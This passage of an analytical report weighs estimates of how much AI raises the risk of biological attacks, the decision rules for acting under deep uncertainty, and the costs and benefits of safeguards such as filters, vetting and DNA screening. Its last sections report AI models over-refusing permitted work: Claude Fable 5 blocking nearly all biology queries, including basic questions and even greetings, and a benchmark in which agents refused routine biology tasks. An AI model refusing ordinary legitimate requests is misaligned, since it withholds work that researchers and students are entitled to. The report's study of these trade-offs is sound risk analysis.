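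The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

These figures imply an increase of at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, because the probability rises by 1.2 percentage points and each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people (0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200). The implied increase must be higher than this, because some of these epidemics would kill far more than 100,000 people. If they killed 2.5 million on average, the increase would be 30,000 deaths a year. The survey is therefore compatible with an increase of 12,000 a year, but does not confirm it.

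The two studies also measure different things. The survey covers epidemics with any human cause, while Righetti covers only those caused by lone attackers and very small groups, which should make the survey's probabilities higher. But the survey counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, while Righetti's threshold is 10,000, which should make the survey's probabilities lower. Righetti also used answers from the same survey to help estimate several of his factors, so the studies' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

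The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task, slightly below the 1.5% for a high test score. This is puzzling, because a high score should be worrying mainly because it suggests that people could do such work, so success by half of non-experts should be at least as alarming. Respondents may have taken the high score as a sign of rapid progress in other areas, or found it hard to distinguish probabilities this small.

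AI had in fact already reached the level in the virology scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should therefore be 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But the experts might also have responded to the early result by deciding that the test was less informative than they had thought. (They expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk.)

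### The six-step method

Righetti's model starts from one hypothetical trial result. Murray and colleagues propose a more general procedure, which would produce a risk estimate for a real AI system from its test scores. They developed it mainly on cyberattacks and intend it to work for biological weapons too. It has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The assessor lists possible attackers, targets and methods, then selects a representative set. In the cyber example there were 560 possible combinations.
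2. **Build a model of each scenario.** It includes the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of completing each stage, and the harm from a success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Analysts use historical rates and case studies to fill in the model for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and a specialist reviews the result.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** These are usually benchmarks. They should be relevant to the scenario, widely accepted, and hard enough that the best models do not already get nearly everything right.
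5. **Connect the indicators to the model.** Experts estimate how each input would change if an AI system could complete a benchmark task of a given difficulty but nothing harder.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation produces a range for the total, which supports statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than Y in damage this year".

For the fifth step, the experts make estimates alone, then discuss and revise them. They give a low value, a high value, a best guess and their confidence in the range. Each estimate applies to a particular level of ability, so in principle an assessor could look up a new model's score and update the total without consulting the experts again. However, one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the type of attack. Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models to simulate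 the experts.

They checked the third step by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that an attentive reviewer can catch bad estimates in a field with plenty of experience to draw on. A biologist reviewing the chance of an attack that has never happened might find bad estimates harder to catch.

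Murray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses that are especially important for biology. First, the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, so the method probably understates the total when rare, enormous events contribute much of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately. Second, the method does not yet account for more people making attempts as the chance of success rises. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts to account for this, which is crude but better than leaving it out.

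### Why one team declined to give a figure

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the same six steps to cyber and biological risk. For cyberattacks, their main estimate was $67.9 billion in added harm a year. For biological attacks, they set out the structure of the calculation but gave no number for attempts, deaths or the total.

Anterola and colleagues call the difference between cyber and biological estimates "one of kind, not degree". They argue that cyber analysts can compare each term with something observable, such as breach reports or an AI system's performance on a simulated network, and correct it if it is wrong. In biology, they consider the number of sophisticated modern attacks to be effectively zero. Nobody has observed the chance of completing such an attack, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Structured discussion can make experts' estimates more precise, but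 it cannot test them against attacks that have not happened.

They also found no suitable biological indicator for the fourth step. Some tests no longer distinguish between models, others cover only part of an attack, and the most relevant trials belong to one company and are hard for outsiders to repeat. SaferAI, where Murray and his co-authors work, leads the risk modelling in the FAR.AI consortium that is trying to fill this gap for the EU.

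They describe a threshold, rather than a casualty figure, that regulators might use once the evidence exists. It would, for example, trigger stronger safeguards if at least 10% of simulations showed AI more than doubling an attack's chance of success, with the improvement concentrated in the stages that currently hold attackers back. This avoids estimating attempts or deaths but, like any ratio, ignores the starting chance of success. The factor of two comes from Anthropic's trials, where it described the quality of written protocols, not their chance of working.

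### The case for publishing a number anyway

The lack of outcomes is a serious objection to treating Righetti's total as a measurement, but a weaker one to publishing an estimate, partly because the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, as Murray and colleagues point out. The earlier calculation showed that a 50-year record without such attacks can rule out the highest rates, but cannot check rates as low as Righetti's central estimates.

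Researchers can also test individual factors without waiting for an attack. Degree statistics help establish how many people have the relevant training, and laboratory trials with safe materials provide evidence on how many could do the work. In the trial described earlier, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks, compared with Righetti's estimate of 1% for science graduates. The figures are not directly comparable because the trial was easier in several ways, but a series of such results could show that his estimate was wrong. Anyone could then change that factor in the public version of his model and see the effect.

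The refusal also looks less principled beside the cyber estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe all their cyber inputs as illustrative. Their baseline is about $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they adjusted the figures for individual types of attack to match that total. Their multipliers for different ways of releasing a model are their own guesses. If readers can be trusted with this estimate, they can probably also handle a biological one that has a wider range and a stronger warning.

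Like Ezell and colleagues, Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make disagreements easier to see, and they add that numbers make it easier to compare AI with other dangers. A developer's prediction that a model will increase risk tenfold can be proved wrong, which is hardly possible if the prediction is only that risk will increase "significantly". This helps less in biology, where decades might pass before anyone noticed a tenfold increase in a very rare event. But readers can still examine the assumptions behind a numerical estimate. They can see from Righetti's, for example, that most of the increase in his AI scenario depends on judgements beyond the trial result.

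Some of his results are also more robust than the total. The sevenfold rise in the probability of an epidemic does not depend on the 20% chance that an attempt causes one, because he uses the same figure with and without AI. It also does not depend on deaths per epidemic. If his estimate of those deaths were wrong by a factor of ten, expected deaths would be wrong by the same factor, but the rise in probability would still be sevenfold.

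People may repeat the number without its conditions. Saying "AI will cause 12,000 deaths a year" would misstate Righetti's finding, because he assumed a level of AI assistance that no trial has shown, included no safeguards, covered one type of attack and reported the difference between two medians. Publishing the range and the inputs reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The disagreement is partly about how the estimate would be used. Anterola and colleagues want a common threshold that auditors could apply to every company, which would not work if two competent teams' estimates might differ by a factor of ten. A developer choosing between filters and vetted access can use a rougher estimate, provided it knows which assumptions would change its choice.

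## Deciding when the estimates span orders of magnitude

Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths with AI runs from about 1,000 to 300,000 a year. A developer facing a range that wide needs to know where the uncertainty comes from, because more research can reduce only some kinds of uncertainty.

### Chance, ignorance and doubt about the model

A bet on a die can be uncertain in three ways. The first is chance, because even if you know the die is fair, you can't tell which number will come up. The second is ignorance about an input. If you suspect the die is loaded, you are also unsure how likely a six is, and you could reduce that uncertainty by rolling the die many times. The third is doubt about the model. You might have misunderstood the game. Perhaps the host is secretly adding up two dice, and then you would get the wrong odds however carefully you estimated the chance of a six.

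All three kinds of uncertainty apply to biological attacks. Even an assessor who knew that an attack succeeds once every fifty years on average couldn't say in which year. The assessor has only an estimate of the rate, and the formula that produced it may leave something out.

The chance that a model is wrong can add more to a risk estimate than the model's own result. Suppose a careful calculation puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. The assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, in which case the true figure would be 1 in 100. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. That is about six times the calculated figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

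### What a simulation leaves out

A Monte Carlo simulation works well when the values of the inputs are uncertain, because it shows how their ranges combine and which range affects the result most. But it can only reflect the ranges and relationships that someone has put into it.

Many simulations draw each input independently, although errors in the inputs are often correlated. An assessor who underestimates what novices can do in a laboratory may also underestimate how many would try and how many would persist. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, each with a 90% interval from a third of the best guess to three times it. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result's 90% interval runs from about a seventh of the central value to seven times it. If they are perfectly correlated, the interval runs from a twenty-seventh of the central value to 27 times it. The median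 is the same either way, but if the inputs are lognormal, perfect correlation makes the mean almost four times as high, so expected deaths can depend heavily on a correlation that nobody has estimated.

Any route to harm left out of the model has zero probability in every draw. Nobody may have imagined some of these routes, a problem that Carpenter and colleagues want scenario-writers to reduce. Drug regulators mostly avoid this problem. They may not know whether a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know how to recognise and record liver damage. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems for this, and nothing comparable exists for harm from AI. An assessor can't simply raise the total to compensate for missing routes, because the model may also have left out obstacles and defences.

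A fixed distribution also doesn't account for how attackers react to safeguards. If a filter stops 80% of the people who try to misuse a model, but half of those it stops find equivalent help elsewhere, it has kept only 40% of the original group from getting help. Selgelid (2016) calls the likelihood of any particular malicious act "arguably inestimable" in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health.

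Asking more experts helps less if they have all read the same papers, because they may share the same errors. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a thousand experts is no more informative than averaging two whose errors are independent. Righetti's eleven reviewers had all read his draft, so they probably amount to far fewer than eleven independent judgements.

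### Two estimates from one accident record

An earlier dispute in biology, over gain-of-function research, shows how widely competent people can disagree. Such research makes pathogens more transmissible or more virulent, usually to help prepare for pandemics. In 2012 two teams published experiments that made bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, after several safety lapses in government laboratories, the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research.

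Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They put the chance that such an infection would spread globally at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They estimated that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, for an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

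(The low end contains a slip. If a pandemic infected 24% of seven billion people and killed 1% of them, about 17 million would die, not 2 million. The expected toll of 2,000 is roughly right for 17 million, since 0.01% of that is 1,700.)

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, said at a symposium that December that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. A month later, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he started from the same records and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

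| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a staff infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 million to 1.4 billion | No figure, but he considered theirs unrealistic |
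| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | No figure, but he called the risk "negligible" |

Even with the highest death toll in the table, Fouchier's rate implies only about 0.04 expected deaths a year, compared with 1.4 million. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 40 million because of the following changes.

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the probability by a factor of |
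|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, of which the records had none, so he assumed fewer than one | 4 |
| Counting per person, with 10 people in his laboratory instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Extra equipment, training and procedures | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 |
| Drugs after a possible exposure | 5 |
| Less infectious staff, thanks to the vaccine and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
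| Weaker spread among people than a pandemic strain | 2 |

The first two changes reinterpret the data and together account for a factor of about 14. The other six account for a factor of nearly 3 million. Fouchier based the vaccine and drug figures on published efficacy, but assumed a value of 10 for the first safety factor and acknowledged that nobody knew its actual size.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenged almost every row. The infection rate could still be above 1 in 2,044 even though no viral infections were seen in 2,044 laboratory-years. A common rule puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of years observed, or 0.15%, barely below their original 0.2%. Laboratories in several other countries had recorded accidental viral infections, and many more probably went unreported. The original 0.2% already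 reflected many workers who had been vaccinated or treated promptly, so reducing it again for vaccines and drugs counted the same protection twice. They thought a factor of 5 to 8 was realistic in place of the first factor of 100, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

Their most important objection is to multiplying the safeguards' risk reductions together, because a single mistake can defeat most of the safeguards at once. In three recent incidents, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly believing it was safe. The people exposed by such a mistake are somewhere else and have no reason to take precautions. Suppose Fouchier's protections cut the risk 3-million-fold for accidents inside his laboratory, but 1% of accidents happen outside it, where none of the protections apply. The overall reduction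 is then only about a hundredfold.

Fouchier had some good arguments. His laboratory was surely safer than the average one in the records, and he reported that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed reasons why their own figures might be too high, including better containment and the chance that results in ferrets would not carry over to people. Their upper figure of 1.4 million also combines the highest value of every input.

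Fouchier's argument that the viruses would spread poorly among people also weakens the case for the research, as Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out. If only one in four strains that spread between ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters. But health officials who used the experiments to decide which natural strains to worry about would be misled three times out of four. An assessor who accounts for an uncertainty when estimating the risks has to account for it when estimating the benefits too.

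The figure of 33 billion years is also hard to believe because it requires far more confidence in Fouchier's argument than a chain of assumed safety factors can justify. If there is one chance in a thousand that his reasoning is badly wrong and the true rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, the lowest his critics gave, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million a year to the expected rate, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

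Gryphon Scientific later carried out a full assessment for the American government. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from this research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, and judged deliberate misuse about as serious. This range for the whole country overlaps with the one Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for a single laboratory, so they may have been too pessimistic. It is still vastly higher than Fouchier's figure. After completing the assessment, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the field still lacked basic research on safety.

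The total risk also depends on the number of laboratories. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a low risk at each one adds up over facilities and years. The paper cites a 2017 count of 14 laboratories working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals. At the rates Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, 14 laboratories would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic within ten years.

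AI developers could repeat Fouchier's mistake by treating their safeguards as independent. If a filter, an identity check and account monitoring each stop 90% of misuse, multiplying their failure rates implies that one attempt in a thousand gets through, but this ignores that someone who steals the model's weights avoids all three. Assessors of epidemic attacks also have no equivalent of the accident record that both sides argued about in the gain-of-function dispute.

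### Four rules applied to the same figures

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do. Selgelid illustrates this with a hypothetical gain-of-function project that might help control a natural pandemic but might also cause one. The table summarises his figures.

| | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 9.66 million |
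| Chance of at least 100 million deaths | 10% | 5.7% |
| Chance of at least 1 billion deaths | 0% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in the worst case | 100 million | 2.5 billion |

**Expected value** favours the research, which prevents 340,000 expected deaths. But this result depends on Selgelid's estimate that the worst outcome has a probability of 0.06%. Raising that to 0.08% would add 500,000 expected deaths and reverse the result, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

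Some people would reject the research even if the figures were exact. In another of Selgelid's examples, you roll a die once, losing $100,000 on a six and winning $20,001 on anything else. On average you gain 83 cents, yet almost anyone who isn't rich would refuse, because a one-in-six chance of losing their home is too high. Averages are most persuasive when a gamble is small or people can repeat it many times, and neither is true of risking a global catastrophe.

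**A limit on the probability of catastrophe** can favour either option, depending on what counts as a catastrophe. The research nearly halves the chance of catastrophe if the term means 100 million deaths, but creates a new danger if it means a billion. Such limits work best where there is plenty of experience. Koessler and colleagues mention an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can test parts and learn from a huge number of flights, but a developer has no comparable way to check a one-in-a-billion limit on epidemic attacks.

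Under a **worst-case rule**, often called maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rules out the research because 2.5 billion deaths is worse than 100 million, and would do so even if the chance of 2.5 billion deaths were one in a trillion or the research would almost certainly save millions of lives. An AI model that lets many more people do what experts can already do may leave the worst possible attack unchanged. Maximin would then provide no reason to restrict the model, however many attacks it added.

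A strong version of **precaution** forbids any action that might cause serious harm. Both options here might, so it forbids both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Selgelid discusses, therefore prefers a version that applies only to catastrophes whose likelihood passes some threshold. If a catastrophe means a billion deaths, a threshold of 0.01% rules out the research and a threshold of 1% allows it. This version is nearly the same as a limit on probability, except that the decision-maker may act on a rough judgement that the threshold has been passed.

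Selgelid thinks that expected value, the worst case and the best case can all deserve weight, depending on the stakes, and that in a democracy the balance should reflect how much risk the public wants to take. For an AI release, expected deaths seem the best starting point, but the chance of the very largest outcomes should be checked separately. The developer should report both numbers, because a model that adds many small attacks can have the same expected deaths as one that adds a tiny chance of a billion deaths.

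### "We could not rule it out"

AI companies have so far relied mostly on a form of precaution. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a standard with stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections. But Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need" for the standard.

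Other companies did much the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several major developers added safeguards to new systems in 2025 because they could not rule out that the systems could help novices develop weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as a precautionary approach taken despite incomplete evidence about real-world risks.

The justification is that the two possible errors have unequal costs. If a developer adds a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, some legitimate users lose time or go without an answer. If it omits a filter that turns out to be necessary, people may die. Acting is worthwhile, on average, when

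**probability that the danger is real > cost of the safeguard / harm it would prevent if the danger is real**

If the harm prevented would be fifty times the cost of the protections, a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify them. A developer in that position would be wrong to wait for proof. Anthropic mentions that by acting early, it could also test and refine the protections before it was sure it needed them.

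The main weakness of the phrase "cannot rule out" is that it gives no probability. It applies equally to a 40% chance and a 0.01% chance. It also becomes easier to say as the evidence gets weaker. If none of 60 novices completes a task, the rule of dividing three by the number of participants leaves open a success rate of up to 5%. With 600 novices, the limit is 0.5%. A developer that ran the smaller study would therefore have more grounds for restricting its model, and one that ran no study would have the most. Taken literally, the principle could justify withholding every future model from every biologist.

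A capability is also only a proxy for risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out. A company that can't rule out a capability may therefore still know very little about whether the risk is large enough to justify its response.

The objection is weaker against a narrow filter than against withholding a model, because a small probability of danger can justify the filter. Anthropic also did not apply the higher standard to every model. It cleared Sonnet 3.7, and it said it would continue to evaluate Opus 4. A developer could answer most of the objection by stating, before it tests a model, how likely the danger would have to be to justify each safeguard and what result would lead it to remove that safeguard.

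### When another study is worth the wait

A developer that can't decide may want more evidence, and it can estimate the value of that evidence in advance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model's uplift adds 12,000 deaths a year (Righetti's central figure) and an 80% chance that it adds none. A safeguard would halve any added deaths, but its drawbacks would be as bad as losing 3,000 lives a year.

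If the developer acts now, the safeguard prevents an expected 0.2 × 6,000 = 1,200 deaths a year. Its burden on society is equivalent to 3,000 deaths a year, so adding it leaves society worse off by the equivalent of 1,800 deaths a year. On these figures, the developer should not add the safeguard.

Now suppose a perfect study could reveal whether the uplift is real. If it is real (a 20% chance), the developer adds the safeguard, for a net gain of 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000 life-equivalents a year. If it isn't (an 80% chance), the developer does nothing, for a gain of zero. The expected gain with the study is therefore 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 life-equivalents a year. Without the study, the best choice was to do nothing, for a gain of zero, so the information is worth 600 a year.

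A higher initial probability reverses the first result.

| Chance that the uplift is real | Net gain from acting now | Net gain with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1,800 | 600 | 600 |
| 50% | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 600 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 80% | 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 |

The developer should act now if the probability that the danger is real is above 50%, because the safeguard would then prevent 6,000 deaths and its drawbacks are equivalent to 3,000 deaths. More information is worth most at 50%, where the choice is hardest. At 20% it could reveal a danger the developer would have ignored, and at 80% it could prevent the developer from adopting a safeguard that would have done nothing.

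The choice of summary statistic for the harm can also reverse the decision. If the developer used the rough difference between means, 50,000 deaths, instead of Righetti's difference between medians, the safeguard would prevent 0.2 × 25,000, or 5,000, expected deaths a year, and the developer should add it immediately, even at a 20% probability.

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study detects real uplift 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. With the original 20% chance of real uplift, there is a 16% chance of a correct alarm and an 8% chance of a false one. The developer adds the safeguard in both cases, for an average gain of 0.16 × 6,000 − 0.24 × 3,000, or 240 a year. If the false alarm rate were 30%, an alarm would be right only 40% of the time. That is below the 50% the developer needs, so no result could change its decision, and the study would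 have no value for that decision.

Small trials, by contrast, can miss real effects. The laboratory trial of novices had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With that sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, a study would be worth about 96 life-equivalents a year in this example. Delay also reduces a study's value. If a study takes a year and a better model replaces the one being studied after eighteen months, even a perfect answer is useful for only six months and worth about 300 life-equivalents in total.

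The developer should add the safeguard while it waits for the year-long study and remove it if the study finds no uplift, because at a 60% probability, going without it for that year loses an average of 600. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a similar case for pausing gain-of-function funding until a proper risk assessment was complete. Opponents feared lasting damage to laboratories and careers, but Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the pause affected only 18 of more than 250 government-funded projects on influenza and related viruses.

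At a 20% probability, the developer can release the model without the safeguard and study it in the meantime, provided it can add the safeguard later, as it can with a model it hosts itself. If it publishes the weights and a study finds real uplift a year later, the developer can no longer change what people do with their copies, and the 600 a year is lost.

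## Weighing a safeguard's benefit against its cost

A developer should judge a safeguard by the deaths it would prevent, which are usually far fewer than the deaths people fear. If a model adds 12,000 expected deaths a year and a filter would prevent a tenth of them, its benefit is 1,200 deaths avoided a year. The other 10,800 are a good reason to look for a better safeguard, but they don't count toward this filter's benefit. The 2,000 deaths a year that Righetti expects without advanced AI don't count either, unless the filter would prevent some of those too.

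### The break-even rule

A safeguard is worth its cost if

**added deaths × share prevented × value per death avoided > cost of the safeguard**

with everything measured over the same period. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, so his 12,000 added deaths a year come to $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. A safeguard that prevented half of them could therefore cost society up to about $50 billion a year. If the uplift were a hundred times smaller, the limit would be about $500 million.

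The table gives the most a safeguard could cost each year and still break even. Its last row uses the rough difference between the means of Righetti's two scenarios instead of their medians.

| Added deaths a year | Safeguard prevents 10% | Safeguard prevents 50% | Safeguard prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 12,000 | $11 billion | $53 billion | $95 billion |
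| 50,000 | $44 billion | $219 billion | $394 billion |

The limits differ by a factor of almost 4,000, but some decisions are still easy. A filter that costs society $50 million a year passes in every cell, and a restriction that costs $500 billion a year fails in all of them. The developer needs a better estimate only for safeguards whose costs fall between these two.

The share of deaths prevented must include only deaths that the other safeguards would not prevent. Suppose vetted access alone would prevent 80% of the 12,000 deaths, which would be worth $84 billion. If a filter already prevents 60%, 4,800 deaths remain. If vetting would prevent half of those, adding it is worth $21 billion. In the opening example, moving from filters to vetted access prevents 63 deaths a year, which would justify a cost of up to about $550 million a year. Withholding the model from everyone prevents another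 7 deaths a year, which would justify only about $61 million more.

Righetti concludes that a risk of the size he estimates "demands action, but not overreaction". He recommends safeguards aimed at misuse and compares them to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars.

### Putting a price on a death

The $8.75 million is a value of a statistical life from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. It measures the value of small changes in risk across many people, not the value of a particular person's life. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or what extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one death on average.

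The amount people will pay to reduce a risk depends on their wealth, which complicates valuing protection against a global epidemic. Most victims would be poorer than the average American. Using a lower value for them would make a safeguard look less worthwhile because the people it protects are poor, which many people find unacceptable. Using the American value everywhere avoids this, but it may exceed what poorer countries would choose to spend on this risk when they have more urgent ones.

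The figure also comes from small, separate risks, such as those of a dangerous job. An epidemic that killed a million people would also close schools, overwhelm hospitals and damage the economy, so the loss could be much greater than that from a million separate deaths. Righetti leaves illness and economic damage out of his $100 billion. For heavy-tailed risks, the multiplication probably gives too low a total.

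A developer that rejects a $1 billion safeguard expected to prevent 50 deaths has implicitly decided that preventing each death is worth less than $20 million, even if it refuses to put any price on a life.

A more practical objection is that the money spent on a safeguard might save more lives elsewhere. Righetti wants governments to weigh tens of thousands of expected deaths against other priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics and improving global health. This objection matters for safeguards that a government pays for, but less for a filter, because a government can't redirect the hours biologists lose to refused questions into other health programs.

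### What forecasters expected safeguards to achieve

The share of harm a safeguard prevents is harder to estimate than its cost, because nobody has tested safeguards against real attackers. The best available evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute survey. The median expert put the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 0.3% at baseline and 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts the laboratory skill in question. With a package of safeguards, the second estimate fell to 0.4%.

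Under the package, developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions through prompting. Major economies would also require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their customers and screen their orders.

The package lowers the risk by 0.85 percentage points, about 89% of the 0.95 points that AI had added. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the survey's minimum, the package would prevent 850 deaths a year, a benefit worth about $7.4 billion. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would prevent about 21,000 deaths a year, a benefit worth about $186 billion.

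The 89% applies to the whole package, so a developer can't claim it for a filter alone. It may also overstate how much of AI's help the package removes, because screening DNA orders would stop some attackers who don't use AI and so lower the baseline. If screening cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 points under the safeguards, twice the increase measured from the old baseline. The package's total benefit would be the same, but screening could provide some of it without restricting any model.

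### Comparing the safeguards

The table sets out judgements about six kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Likely effect on misuse | Burden on legitimate research | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad refusals | Block most biological help from one product | High for all biologists | Users can switch to another model |
| Targeted refusals | Block help in the most dangerous areas | Low for most, high for fields such as virology | The filter will misjudge some requests |
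| Vetted access | Keeps out most novices | Low for approved users, high for those who can't qualify | Trained scientists with bad intentions may qualify |
| Monitoring | Finds suspicious patterns and may deter people | Little delay, but a loss of privacy | The user may get help before anyone reacts |
| Withholding weights | Keeps the developer's other safeguards in force | High for people who need to modify or privately run the model | Ends when an equivalent open model arrives |
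| Screening DNA orders | Can stop an attacker whichever model they used | Some checks and delay | Needs wide adoption |

Developers can combine most of these safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that the experts it consulted favoured layers of defence across AI and biology, including safeguards on models, access controls and screening of DNA orders. A RAND report covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) outlines nine strategies for different kinds of attacker. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, cautions that the right measure depends on the model and how the developer makes it available. For instance, a filter on a hosted chatbot does not apply to a copy of the model's weights on someone's own computer.

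Targeted refusals and vetted access seem the best first choices for a hosted model, because they concentrate the burden where the danger is. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals, argues that developers don't have to choose between refusing broad categories of biology and permitting nearly everything. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, likewise want "a scalpel rather than an ax", with evaluators focusing first on abilities that could lead to pandemics. A targeted approach fits the break-even rule when a few areas of biology account for most expected deaths. It works less well if attackers can assemble what they need from questions that each look harmless.

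The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for advanced capabilities and monitor accounts. Dario Amodei said in June that access programmes could build on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already have for dangerous materials. Vetting would then place little burden on those companies, but independent researchers, students and small laboratories may have no such protocols.

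Monitoring burdens users in a different way, by reducing their privacy. A company developing a drug, for example, may not want an AI developer to keep records of its questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that stores such data on infrastructure the customer controls, which Anthropic says gives customers full privacy while still preventing misuse. If that is right, monitoring could become much less burdensome with little loss of protection.

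### What over-refusal costs

A recent example of a broad restriction is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic expected the filter to block many harmless requests. The company accepted these false positives because misuse could be catastrophic and because the block let it offer the model to people in other fields.

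Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes a user who could not get Fable to explain mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher, found that it refused every question he asked, and suspected that the biology in his chat history was the cause. Blocked users normally got an answer from a less capable model, so they usually lost only what Fable's answer would have added. Unutmaz reported that even "hello" failed, which left him unable to use Fable at all.

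About two months later, Anthropic rewrote its filter's rules. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to the company's figures. Virology and toxicology remained blocked. If the new filter stops as many dangerous requests as the old one, most of the original rerouting added no safety, and the first version would fail the necessity test today. It might still have passed in June, when the realistic alternatives may have been a worse filter or a later release for everyone.

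By September Anthropic had set up a biology access programme with the US government. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that the more restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 was available to vetted partners in fields including the life sciences.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) measured refusals across 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them act as agents. Many refused routine biology tasks at significant rates, which the paper calls a "real cost to legitimate research". The rates varied so much between companies that the paper finds no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety.

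A better filter can interfere less with legitimate work. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared filters on 300 harmless prompts about proteins. A general-purpose filter wrongly refused 11.3% of them, while the paper's own filter, built on a model trained on biomedical text, refused 1.0% (three prompts). The specialised filter also lowered models' scores on a general biology test by at most 0.8 percentage points. Reminding the model to behave safely, an alternative safeguard, cut one model's score on that test from 46.7% to 36.6%, so a safeguard can make answers worse even when it doesn't cause a refusal. The sample of harmless prompts is small, and the specialised filter's detection rate fell to 92% when people concealed their intentions.

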